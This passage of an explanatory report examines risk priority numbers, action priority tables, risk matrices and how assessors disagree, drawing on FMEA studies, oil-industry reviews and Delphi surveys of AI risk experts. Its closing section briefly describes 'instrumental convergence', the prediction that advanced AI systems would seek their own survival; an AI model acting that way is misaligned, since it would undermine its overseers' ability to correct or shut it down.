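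Franceschini and Galetto propose a more flexible method that also avoids arithmetic on the ratings. If severity, occurrence and detection are equally important, the lowest of the three ratings decides a failure's priority. If a team decides that one of them matters less, a low rating on it lowers the priority less. Franceschini and Galetto tried four sets of weights on the fan, and each of the four failures came first once. A ranking can therefore depend heavily on what the team cares about, and the RPN hides this by weighting all three ratings equally. But with equal weights, their method oddly gives a near-certain safety hazard with a detection rating of 1 the same priority as a failure rated 1 for everything.

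Flaig would replace the severity and occurrence ratings with an estimated cost and probability of failure, which people can legitimately multiply, but he then divides the result by 11 minus the detection rating. Even perfect detection would reduce the risk only to a tenth, a fraction as arbitrary as the ratings he replaced. Multiplying by the estimated probability that a failure escapes detection would be more consistent.

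### The action priority table

In 2019, AIAG and VDA, the American and German car industry bodies, replaced the RPN with a table. A team still gives the same three ratings, but it looks up their combination in the table to find an action priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must reduce the risk or explain in writing why the existing controls are enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team may leave things as they are.

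The table gives severity the most weight and detection the least. Barsalou shows that an RPN of 100 can correspond to a high priority (10 × 5 × 2), a medium one (2 × 10 × 5) or a low one (5 × 2 × 10). For failures with a severity rating of 9 or 10, his version of the table is as follows.

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
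| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

This is an improvement. It avoids multiplying ratings, and a frequent, deadly failure can't get a low priority just because inspectors usually catch it. But the table still has thresholds, and some are more abrupt than an RPN cut-off. A failure with a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 4 has a high priority if its occurrence rating is 4, but a low priority if it is 3, skipping medium. The RPNs would be 160 and 120, so the old rule of acting at 100 would have required action in both cases.

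The bottom row is even more sensitive. A deadly failure that nobody can detect goes from low to high priority when its occurrence score rises from 1 to 2. On Quality-One's scale, a 1 means no more than one failure in 100,000 items. To be 95% confident of that, a team would need about 300,000 items without a failure. For a new product, or any rare disaster, the choice between 1 and 2 is likely to be a matter of opinion, even though it determines whether the team has to act.

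The table doesn't necessarily save work either. In Barsalou's simulation, 32% of the combinations had a high priority, about 53% had a high or medium priority, and 51% had an RPN of 100 or more. A company that switched from acting on RPNs of 100 or more to acting on high and medium priorities would therefore have about as much to do. It would save much work only if it acted on high priorities alone. About 8% of the high priorities had RPNs below 100, so the table would catch some risks that the RPN threshold missed. The simulation used every rating equally often, which real teams don't, so these percentages may differ in practice.

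Someone also has to decide which priority goes in each cell of the table. Durivage recommends action priorities to makers of drugs and medical devices and offers a simplified table with three grades for each rating. A failure in the middle grade on all three ratings gets a high priority in that table, but a failure with three 5s gets a low priority in the carmakers' table. The grades are defined differently, so neither table is necessarily wrong, but "high" doesn't mean the same thing in both. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, describes such tables as specific to each company.

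### Keeping the RPN but trusting it less

ICH's revised guideline for drug makers doesn't ban RPNs. ICH's training slides describe them as a way to inform priorities and tell companies not to accept a risk on the RPN alone. Teams should also use a second set of considerations, such as a rule to reduce any high-severity risk as far as possible. They should be especially careful near a cut-off, justify any cut-off scientifically, and consider expressing risks in other ways.

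The rule about severity is the most useful part of this advice, because it protects against the worst reversals and is easy to check. The advice about scores near a cut-off is vaguer. If a company with a cut-off of 50 takes a second look at every score from 40 to 60, it creates new cut-offs at 40 and 60. These do less harm, though, because they only affect whether a risk is discussed again.

Defenders of FMEA argue that the scores matter less than the work behind them. The carmakers' 2008 manual, quoted in Omnex's *Understanding AIAG-VDA System/Design FMEA* (2019), attributes much of the benefit to what people learn from team discussions. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the RPN, because a team could have the same discussion without multiplying the ratings. Even Wheeler thinks an FMEA is better than nothing before production starts, when a team has no data and may have overlooked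 something.

The RPN is easier to defend as only a suggestion of where to start. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) describes it as a measure of priority rather than risk, and advises working on a score of 900 before a score of 30. This is usually sound when the gap is that large, because a score of 900 requires at least a 9 on every scale, while a score of 30 requires at least one rating of 3 or less. But this argument doesn't justify working on a score of 108 before a score of 100.

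It also assumes that the team will eventually get to the other risks. According to Barsalou, an FMEA can have hundreds of lines, and teams often stop when they run out of time or money. The order then determines which risks the company accepts, even if nobody has set a cut-off. RPNs are reasonably safe for setting priorities if the team separately reviews every severe failure, whatever its score.

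RPNs can also help a team compare versions of the same process. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of checking proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer. Experts rated 44 possible failures without any checks on individual patients' treatments, and then with each of three kinds of check. Analyzing the machine's log files reduced the total RPN by 40.3%, measuring the radiation dose reduced it by 34.7%, and recalculating the dose independently reduced it by 8.5%.

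Emert and colleagues accept the standard criticisms of RPNs and do not treat these percentages as reductions in actual risk. They consider the comparison justified if the scales stay the same throughout, every change is measured from the same starting point, conclusions rest on broad patterns instead of single scores, and the uncertainty is treated as approximate. These conditions avoid many of the problems with cut-offs, but the totals still depend on the labels. A team can test how much the labels affect the results by recalculating the totals with several other sets that keep the same order. The method with the 8.5% reduction would probably stay last, but 40.3% and 34.7% are close enough that different labels might reverse their order.

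## When does a risk matrix rank risks wrongly?

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. A team places each risk in a cell, and the cell's color gives the rating, usually green for acceptable, yellow for a risk to watch and reduce if possible, and red for unacceptable. A matrix avoids one of the main faults of the risk priority number because nobody has to multiply ratings, but it can still put risks in the wrong order.

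*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* works through an example of two fuel leaks from Cox (2008), *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, an American military safety standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The first leak is rated medium because an ounce of fuel is negligible, and the second is rated high because a 10-pound spill is more severe. But the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

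### Three conditions for coloring a grid

Cox derived the rules a risk matrix must follow for its colors to agree with the size of the risks. The argument assumes that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 in equal bands, and that the size of a risk is likelihood × severity. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, an Eight to Late blog post explaining the proof, sets out three conditions.

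Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one. This seemingly modest requirement rules out many grids. Risks of equal size form a curve that slopes downward, because a more severe risk needs a lower likelihood to give the same product. The curve therefore cuts across the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells. Suppose a green cell shares its right edge with a red cell at a severity of 0.5, and both cover likelihoods from 0.5 to 0.75. A risk near the top of the green cell (0.49 × 0.74 = 0.36) is then larger than one near the bottom of the red cell (0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26), so red and green cells can't share an edge. A red cell also can't be in the bottom row or the left column, since every cell there includes risks close to zero.

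Betweenness means that a risk whose likelihood and severity both rise must pass through an intermediate color between green and red. Otherwise a slight change in an estimate could move a risk straight from the lowest rating to the highest. No 2×2 grid meets this condition, because its green and red cells touch at the center.

Consistent coloring means that risks of equal size get the same color. No grid can do this completely, so Cox requires it only for red and green. If the curves of equal risk that run through a cell also run through green cells but not red ones, the cell must be green, and the same rule applies to red. Only the remaining cells can be yellow. Without consistent coloring, a designer could satisfy the other two conditions by making almost the whole grid yellow.

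Together, the conditions leave only one way to color a 3×3 grid with three colors.

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green | Green | Green |

A 4×4 grid also has only one permitted coloring, and a 5×5 grid has two. The 4×4 coloring is green along the left and bottom edges and red in the four cells at the top right.

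Many safety managers would immediately reject the 3×3 grid because it gives a green rating to a 30% chance of the worst possible disaster. Probability times severity is only 0.3 in this case, and the grid assigns colors by that product. An organization may reasonably give severity more weight than the product does, as the carmakers do in their action priority table. But it then has to break Cox's rules, and its colors no longer show which risks have the greatest expected harm.

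### What the colors leave open

Even in a grid that follows the rules, the colors guarantee the order of two risks only if one is red and the other green, because yellow overlaps with both. In the 3×3 grid, a yellow risk can be as small as 0.12 (0.34 × 0.34), while a green one can be as large as 0.33. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, a random pair will contain one red and one green risk only about 12% of the time (2 × 5/9 × 1/9). Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

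A matrix can still rank some of the other 90% correctly. It gives no basis for choosing between two risks of the same color, but if one is yellow and the other green, the yellow one is usually larger. With risks spread evenly over the 3×3 grid, the average yellow risk is nearly four times the size of the average green one.

Range compression is harder to justify, because the matrix discards differences that the assessors may know about. In an oil-drilling example, the top severity band, "catastrophic", starts at a loss of $20 million. A $20 million loss would get the same rating as a $50 billion one, roughly what BP lost after the blowout of its Macondo well, although the second is 2,500 times the first.

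### When every medium risk is smaller than every low one

Assuming an even spread of risks also favors the matrix. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that frequent harms tend to be mild and severe ones rare, partly because organizations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Cox showed that when risks follow this pattern, a matrix can rank them less accurately than a coin toss would.

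Take a 2×2 grid that divides both scales at 0.5. A risk is low if its likelihood and severity are both below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that likelihood falls as severity rises, so that every risk lies on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

| Severity | Likelihood | Size of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
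| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

The size of each risk is severity × (0.75 − severity). This peaks at about 0.141 when severity is 0.375, and falls to 0.125 when severity is 0.25 or 0.5. Between those two points, likelihood and severity are both below 0.5, so the rating is low, but the product is above 0.125. Beyond them, one of the two values is above 0.5, so the rating is medium, but the product is below 0.125. No risk on the line can be high, because its likelihood and severity would have to add up to more than 1. Every medium risk on the line is therefore smaller than every low one, so the matrix is wrong whenever it is used to compare a medium risk with a low one, while a random guess would be right half the time.

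The example depends partly on a badly designed grid, since a 2×2 matrix can't satisfy betweenness. The permitted 3×3 grid ranks the same risks correctly. A risk on the line is yellow only if its likelihood and severity are both above ⅓, and every yellow risk on the line is larger than every green one. But nearly 90% of the line is green, so the grid avoids errors mostly by giving most of these risks the same rating. It can still misrank other risks. A likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.3 give a green risk of 0.285, while 0.4 and 0.4 give a yellow risk of only 0.16.

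Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with Canadian data on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition for Cox's reversal, but the matrix still did quite well. Epstein-Barr virus, which it rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than that of any infection it rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after they added four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated medium with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of at least 3 was rated low.

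The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case, and that matrices should inform decisions rather than drive them. Twelve infections are too few to show how often reversals happen elsewhere. The calculated risks also depend on severities that the researchers assigned by judgment, in steps of ten. The evidence of range compression is stronger, because the infections rated low had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

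### Thirty papers from the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for these faults in matrices that engineers had published. According to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, they searched an online library of the industry's papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped 120 from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removed papers that repeated the same example, which left 30.

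All 30 matrices compressed ranges and broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a yellow risk could have a larger expected loss than any red one. For example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million would be yellow and a 45% chance of losing $25 million would be red, although the expected losses are $12.5 million and $11.25 million, respectively. The papers also used the same words differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

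Thomas and colleagues also looked for centering bias, a tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. In the only six papers with enough data, 83% of the likelihood scores and 52% of the severity scores were in the middle of the scale. If people used a five-point scale evenly, 60% of their scores would be 2, 3 or 4, so the severity scores show no sign of centering. The likelihood scores look bunched in the middle, but the engineers may have been assessing risks of moderate likelihood.

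Besides using colors, many companies multiply the scores on the two axes, which reintroduces the problems of the RPN. The result can also depend on whether higher or lower scores mean greater risk. Higher scores meant greater risk in 25 of the papers, and lower scores did in the other five. Thomas and colleagues tried both numbering directions on three possible consequences of losing drilling fluid in a well, with six bands on each scale.

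| Outcome | Assumed cost | Chance | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | $3 million | 40% | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | $12.5 million | 10% | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | $50 million | 5% | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

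The more common method ranks a blowout last and the other ranks it first, although both use the same bands and engineers' judgments. The common method ranks the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses. Adding the scores would at least give the same order in both directions.

Small changes to the bands can also alter the ranking. Thomas and colleagues made each likelihood band's upper limit a fixed multiple of the one below. With a multiple of 2.15, loss of well control ranked first, and severe fluid losses and a blowout tied for second. With a multiple of 2.25, severe fluid losses ranked first and a blowout last. The change raised the top of the fourth band from 9.9% to 11.4%, which moved a 10% chance into a lower band. A matrix designer would have no good reason to prefer one of these limits to the other.

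They also calculated a "lie factor", the proportional change in a quantity divided by the proportional change in its score. In the drilling example, going from the third to the fourth severity band raises the typical loss by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, but raises the score by only a third, so the lie factor is 11.4. In one of the papers, the average lie factor for likelihood was 5,935. These figures show how wrong readers would be if they treated the scores as proportional to the risks, though sensible readers might not do so.

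The review is good evidence that experts recommend badly designed matrices. It can't show how common such matrices are across the industry, because Thomas and colleagues chose only papers that promoted matrices. Some designers may also have broken Cox's rules on purpose, to give severity more weight. Thomas and colleagues didn't trace any bad decision to a matrix, but they also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they think the burden of proof lies with the people who recommend them. They concede that a matrix may be better than nothing, because it gets people to discuss the risks.

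### Losing what the assessor knew

A matrix also hides how sure the assessors are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that each band imposes its own range of uncertainty. Suppose Ruth is confident that the chance of an accident is between 6% and 7%, while Tom's best guess is 6% but he thinks it could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. On a scale with a band from 5% to 25%, both choose that band, which makes Ruth's estimate look vaguer than it is and Tom's look more precise.

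A risk matrix can also rank risks wrongly when people can read one of its scales in two ways. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, lets engineers rate exposure to a dangerous situation by how often it happens or by the share of driving time it takes up. A frequent but brief situation may score high by one measure and low by the other. The choice of measure matters because lowering a borderline rating from the top safety class to the next can halve the work of developing the product.

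### How people read the British government's matrix

The British government publishes a National Risk Register of the most serious risks to the country, from floods to terrorist attacks. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments estimate the likelihood of a reasonable worst-case scenario as a percentage, then convert it to a score from 1 to 5. The bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and over 25%, so each limit is five times the one before. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a likelihood score of 4, or 5–25%, and rates its impact as catastrophic.

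These scores are easy to misread. Lowering a risk from 25% to 5% and lowering another from 1% to 0.2% can each look like a single step, but the first removes 20 percentage points and the second removes 0.8. The same score can also represent different annual probabilities, because departments assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious attacks over two. A 10% chance gets a 4 in both cases, though it is about 2% a year over five years and about 5% a year over two.

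*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on how well people read such a matrix. Participants matched the British population by age and sex, and saw one or two imaginary flood risks at a time. The main test was 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had lowered a likelihood more.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw either a risk matrix or a short paragraph of text. The average scores out of 18 were 7.6 for a standard matrix, 7.2 for one with square cells, 7.8 for one whose cells grew larger toward the dangerous corner, and 7.2 for the text. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

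The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the scales. Some people saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Sutherland and colleagues told everyone that each level was five times greater than the one before. The group with the usual numbers averaged 7.6, and the fivefold group averaged 10.4. The fivefold group's advantage remained substantial when the researchers left out the questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could almost answer by reading the fivefold labels.

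The labels mattered much more than the grid. People who read plain text with the fivefold numbers and a separate key averaged 10.9 out of 18, about the same as the 11.1 for the best matrix, which combined those numbers with progressively larger cells and explanations on the axes. Both groups still got more than a third of the questions wrong, although *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, which ran the study, accurately describes 11 out of 18 as "well over half".

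The randomized design makes this good evidence about the general public. It is weaker evidence about professionals, because relatively few participants were familiar with matrices, and any effect on them may have been too small to detect. The experiment also assumed that impact grows fivefold with each level. The real register's impact scale is ordinal, so assigning "catastrophic" a value of 625 would imply more precision than its authors' knowledge supports.

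### What a better matrix can fix

*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic bands, in which each band's limits are a fixed multiple of the previous band's, to separate risks that differ greatly in size. One option in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* uses such bands on both axes. For example, one likelihood band runs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year, and one severity band runs from 1 to 10 deaths (or the equivalent in injuries).

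Logarithmic bands largely answer Cox's objection that risk matrices misrank risks. If each band on both axes spans a fivefold range, moving up one band on either axis multiplies the risk by five, so a team can reasonably add the two scores. Each cell then covers a 25-fold range of risk. A risk whose total is at least two points higher than another's must be the larger risk. If the totals differ by one point, the order may be wrong, but the risk with the lower total can't be more than five times as large as the other, whereas arbitrary bands put no limit on the error.

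These guarantees fail in the open-ended bands at the edges of the matrix. A likelihood of "under 0.2%" covers both one in 600 and one in a million, and "catastrophic" may have no upper limit. Rare disasters belong where these two bands meet, so range compression remains worst where a mistake would do the most harm. Logarithmic bands also help little when likelihood falls about as fast as severity rises, because most risks then have nearly the same total score. Levine accepted that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated.

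A chart can also show uncertainty separately. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016) reviews several ways to do this and proposes new ones. Tom could draw his estimate as a bar across several bands, while Ruth's would be a short mark within one. This addresses part of Cox's objection that matrices have ambiguous inputs, because readers can see when a rating is uncertain. But assessors still have to decide where to draw the bar, and readers can't use a cell's color to decide what to do about a risk that stretches from green to red.

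Risks with uncertain severity are also hard to place on a matrix. Someone who slips on a wet kitchen floor will probably get a bruise but could die, so the same hazard could go at either end of the severity scale. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, suggests splitting it into separate risks of minor injury, major injury and death. That should help people agree on the ratings. But the split may turn one yellow risk into three green ones, and a matrix provides no way to add them up.

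Talbot, a consultant who helped build a commercial platform for making risk matrices, defends them mainly as a way to start discussions and present information, and thinks it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list of ten. This is a fair reply to complaints about small differences in ranking, but it is less convincing for large ones, such as ranking a blowout last when its expected loss is twice that of the alternatives. Adding and multiplying scores can also give different priorities, although Talbot claims they give the same ones. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 ranks above one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 if we add the scores (6 to 5), but below it if we multiply them (5 to 6).

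Using a matrix only for communication avoids most of the harm from a wrong ranking, but many people also use it to make decisions. Thomas and colleagues report that most oil companies require staff to reduce every red risk, so a risk's color determines whether staff must act on it. Weather services use matrices to choose warning levels. Taggart and Wilke (2025) note in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that this can produce perverse results, and they propose a framework for making such warnings consistent and checking them against what happens. Forecasters can check their warnings because they issue them often, but most users of risk matrices have few outcomes to compare with their ratings.

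No change to the grid answers Cox's objection that organizations can't allocate money well by color alone. Suppose a company can spend $1 million either to remove a yellow risk with an expected loss of $2 million or to reduce a red risk with an expected loss of $5 million by a tenth. Removing the yellow risk is better because it prevents four times as much expected loss, but the matrix doesn't show what a remedy costs or how much it reduces a risk. Talbot agrees that a matrix shouldn't be used to make this choice, and gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, which is a low risk but still worth paying a plumber to fix.

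## How much do assessors disagree about the same risk?

Risk priority numbers and risk matrices can mislead even when assessors agree on the ratings. Assessors often disagree, and a few studies have measured how much by having different people assess the same risk.

### Two hospital teams and the same two drugs

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams of seven carry out the same FMEA in one English hospital trust. The FMEA covered how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team had at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse. Both teams had the same facilitators, ground rules and 10-point scales, held four 90-minute meetings, and agreed their scores by discussion.

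The two teams described the process in much the same way. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, and none of the 17 got the same risk priority number (RPN) from both teams.

| Failure | Team A's RPN | Team B's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Staff can't interpret the test results | 84 | 280 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
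| Patient has no tube into a vein | 16 | 240 |
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| All 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |

No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the trust had acted on every failure with an RPN of 168 or more, it would have addressed three failures using Team A's list but 34 using Team B's.

Shebl reports a 17% overlap between the two teams' lists, or 17 shared failures out of 100 listings. Because this total counts a shared failure twice, even two identical lists would overlap by only 50%. If we count each failure once, the teams shared 17 out of 83, or about 20%. Each team missed two-thirds of the failures the other had found.

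The scores differ in level and in order, which are separate problems. Team B scored almost everything higher. That matters a great deal if the trust uses a cut-off, but not if it addresses the highest-scoring failures first. Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement on order alone. It is 1 if two people rank everything identically, 0 if their rankings are unrelated, and −1 if their rankings are reversed. For the 17 shared failures it is about 0.4, so the teams seem to have agreed somewhat about which failures were worse. With so few failures, however, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

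Shebl used a different statistic, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of whether two sets of scores differ by more than chance would explain. On the shared failures, the teams' severity ratings, detection ratings and RPNs differed significantly, while the difference in their probability ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). Detection seems to have caused much of the disagreement. Team B's total for all 50 failures was 3.2 times Team A's, but only 1.7 times without detection.

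Some of the differences reflect who was on each team. Team A had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step, while Team B had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews.

Two teams are too few to show how much teams usually differ, since one unusually pessimistic team could account for the whole gap in scores. The results also don't show any disagreement within each team, because its members settled on a single score. But both teams worked for the same employer under the same policies, so they had less reason to differ than the staff of two competing AI developers would.

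### What both teams missed

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Team B found 17 of the 50 failures on Team A's list, or 34%. If Team B's 50 failures were also 34% of all the failures, the total would be about 147. The two teams found 83 between them, so both would have missed about 64. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that every failure was equally easy to think of. Obvious failures are more likely to be on both lists, so the true number missed was probably higher.

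At least one of the missing failures was important. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 matched a failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed, although staff reported them more often than any other type of failure.

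The teams also expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff don't report every error, so the teams may have been closer to the truth about frequency. But underreporting can't explain why both teams left out omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. The teams disagreed about almost everything else, and comparing their lists only with each other would not have revealed this shared gap.

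### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The hospital teams had a written description for each score. Assessors who use only words add another source of disagreement, because readers have to guess what the words mean.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings, so "very likely", for example, means more than 90%. In an experiment across 24 countries and 17 languages, psychologists tested whether the public reads the words that way. They randomly assigned people to see either the words alone or the words with the numerical range in brackets, and asked for the lowest and highest probability each statement conveyed. According to a news report by Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of those who saw only words understood them as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw the numbers.

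Most of the errors came from reading the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, so people took "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. In earlier experiments, readers made this mistake even when they had the IPCC's table of definitions, so it seems important to print the probability range beside the word.

Adding the range takes almost no effort and clearly helps, although 60% of readers still got it wrong. The participants were members of the public, and people who read risk assessments professionally may do better. For rare disasters, the range also has to be narrow enough to be useful. The IPCC's "very unlikely" means less than 10%, which covers both one in eleven and one in a million. Anthropic doesn't define "very low", so nobody could mark readers' interpretations of it right or wrong.

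### Hundreds of experts on the same AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of expert opinion on AI risks. It reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi survey, people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

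For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. On average, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if nobody took new precautions (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

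That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the experts disagreed. It shrinks as more people take part, even if they disagree widely. The experts' answers were spread much more widely than the interval. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and an interval of this width implies a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 14 percentage points if 34 people answered and about 31 points if 163 did.

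Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. The experts also disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI, than about risks with some precedent, such as cybercrime. Safety frameworks most need reliable estimates for these severe or unprecedented risks.

The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of the answers being within one point of the median and more than 60% being exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable").

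This suggests that experts agree about extreme cases and differ about moderate ones. That is plausible, but part of the contrast is an artifact of how agreement is defined. An item can only have a median of 5 on a five-point scale if at least half the answers are 5, so it is already close to the 60% needed to count as agreement. A median of 3 requires no such concentration and could even come from a panel split evenly between 1s and 5s.

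*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a separate Delphi study that asked experts for more specific estimates of how AI affects each part of a cyberattack, given the difficulty of the test tasks a model could solve. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, whereas two people can easily differ a hundredfold about the number of attackers. It probably also reflects real uncertainty about what a test score implies for actual attacks.

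Some of the apparent disagreement may have been error. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline, giving an estimate only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every test task linked to one part of the model, although harder tasks should normally imply more help for attackers. A facilitator could ask both experts to check their answers. For fairness, the facilitator should decide beforehand which inconsistencies to query, and query them whichever way they push the result. Anthropic's follow-up to its employee survey didn't meet this standard because it was one-sided.

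### Evidence, words and values

Assessors who rate the same risk differently may have different evidence, understand the question differently, or care about different things. Discussing the evidence further won't help if the problem is the question's wording.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how the wording of a question can change the answer. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. From the same evidence, you could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether one could. Two people assessing an AI model can differ in the same way if one considers whether it will help a terrorist and the other considers whether it could.

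The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had several problems of this kind. When they asked who was responsible for risks to the welfare of AI systems, some experts thought of harm to the AI and others of harm to people. They also asked what would happen if governments and companies took "pragmatic" precautions, which left each expert to imagine a different set of policies. The scale for financial losses had no level for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion. Better definitions would fix these problems, and the researchers changed some definitions after testing the survey on six experts.

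Disagreement about evidence is different because new information can, in principle, reduce it. Saeri and colleagues put most of the disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI in this category. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, suggests that some of them have not come across the same arguments. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

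Reading about AI safety may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to give a random half of the experts the main arguments for and against, and see whether their estimates moved closer together.

Teams with different experience can assess a risk separately, then compare their analyses and adjust them together. Hospitals in Singapore and London did this in *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, an FMEA of moving kidney patients from dialysis in a clinic to dialysis at home. One hospital had decades of experience with home dialysis, while the other was still planning its program.

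Saeri and colleagues think differences in values explain most of the disagreement about who is responsible for AI risks. More evidence won't settle those differences. For example, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for harm caused by its customers' AI depends partly on how much blame we attach to distant causes. Averaging the experts' answers would hide the value judgment that somebody has to make.

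An organization can find out why its assessors disagree by asking each of them for a probability, a rating and a decision. If two assessors, Ruth and Tom, both give a 3% chance of a serious attack, but Ruth calls it "low" and Tom calls it "medium", they need shared definitions of the ratings. If Ruth says 3% and Tom says 15%, they should compare their evidence. If they agree on 3% and on "low", but only Ruth would release the model, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and someone with the authority to decide should do so openly.

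### Does talking about it help?

There is little evidence that discussion brings AI experts much closer to agreement. Saeri and colleagues say their method exposes the disagreements that remain after three rounds but doesn't resolve them. They suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on a study that might settle the matter.

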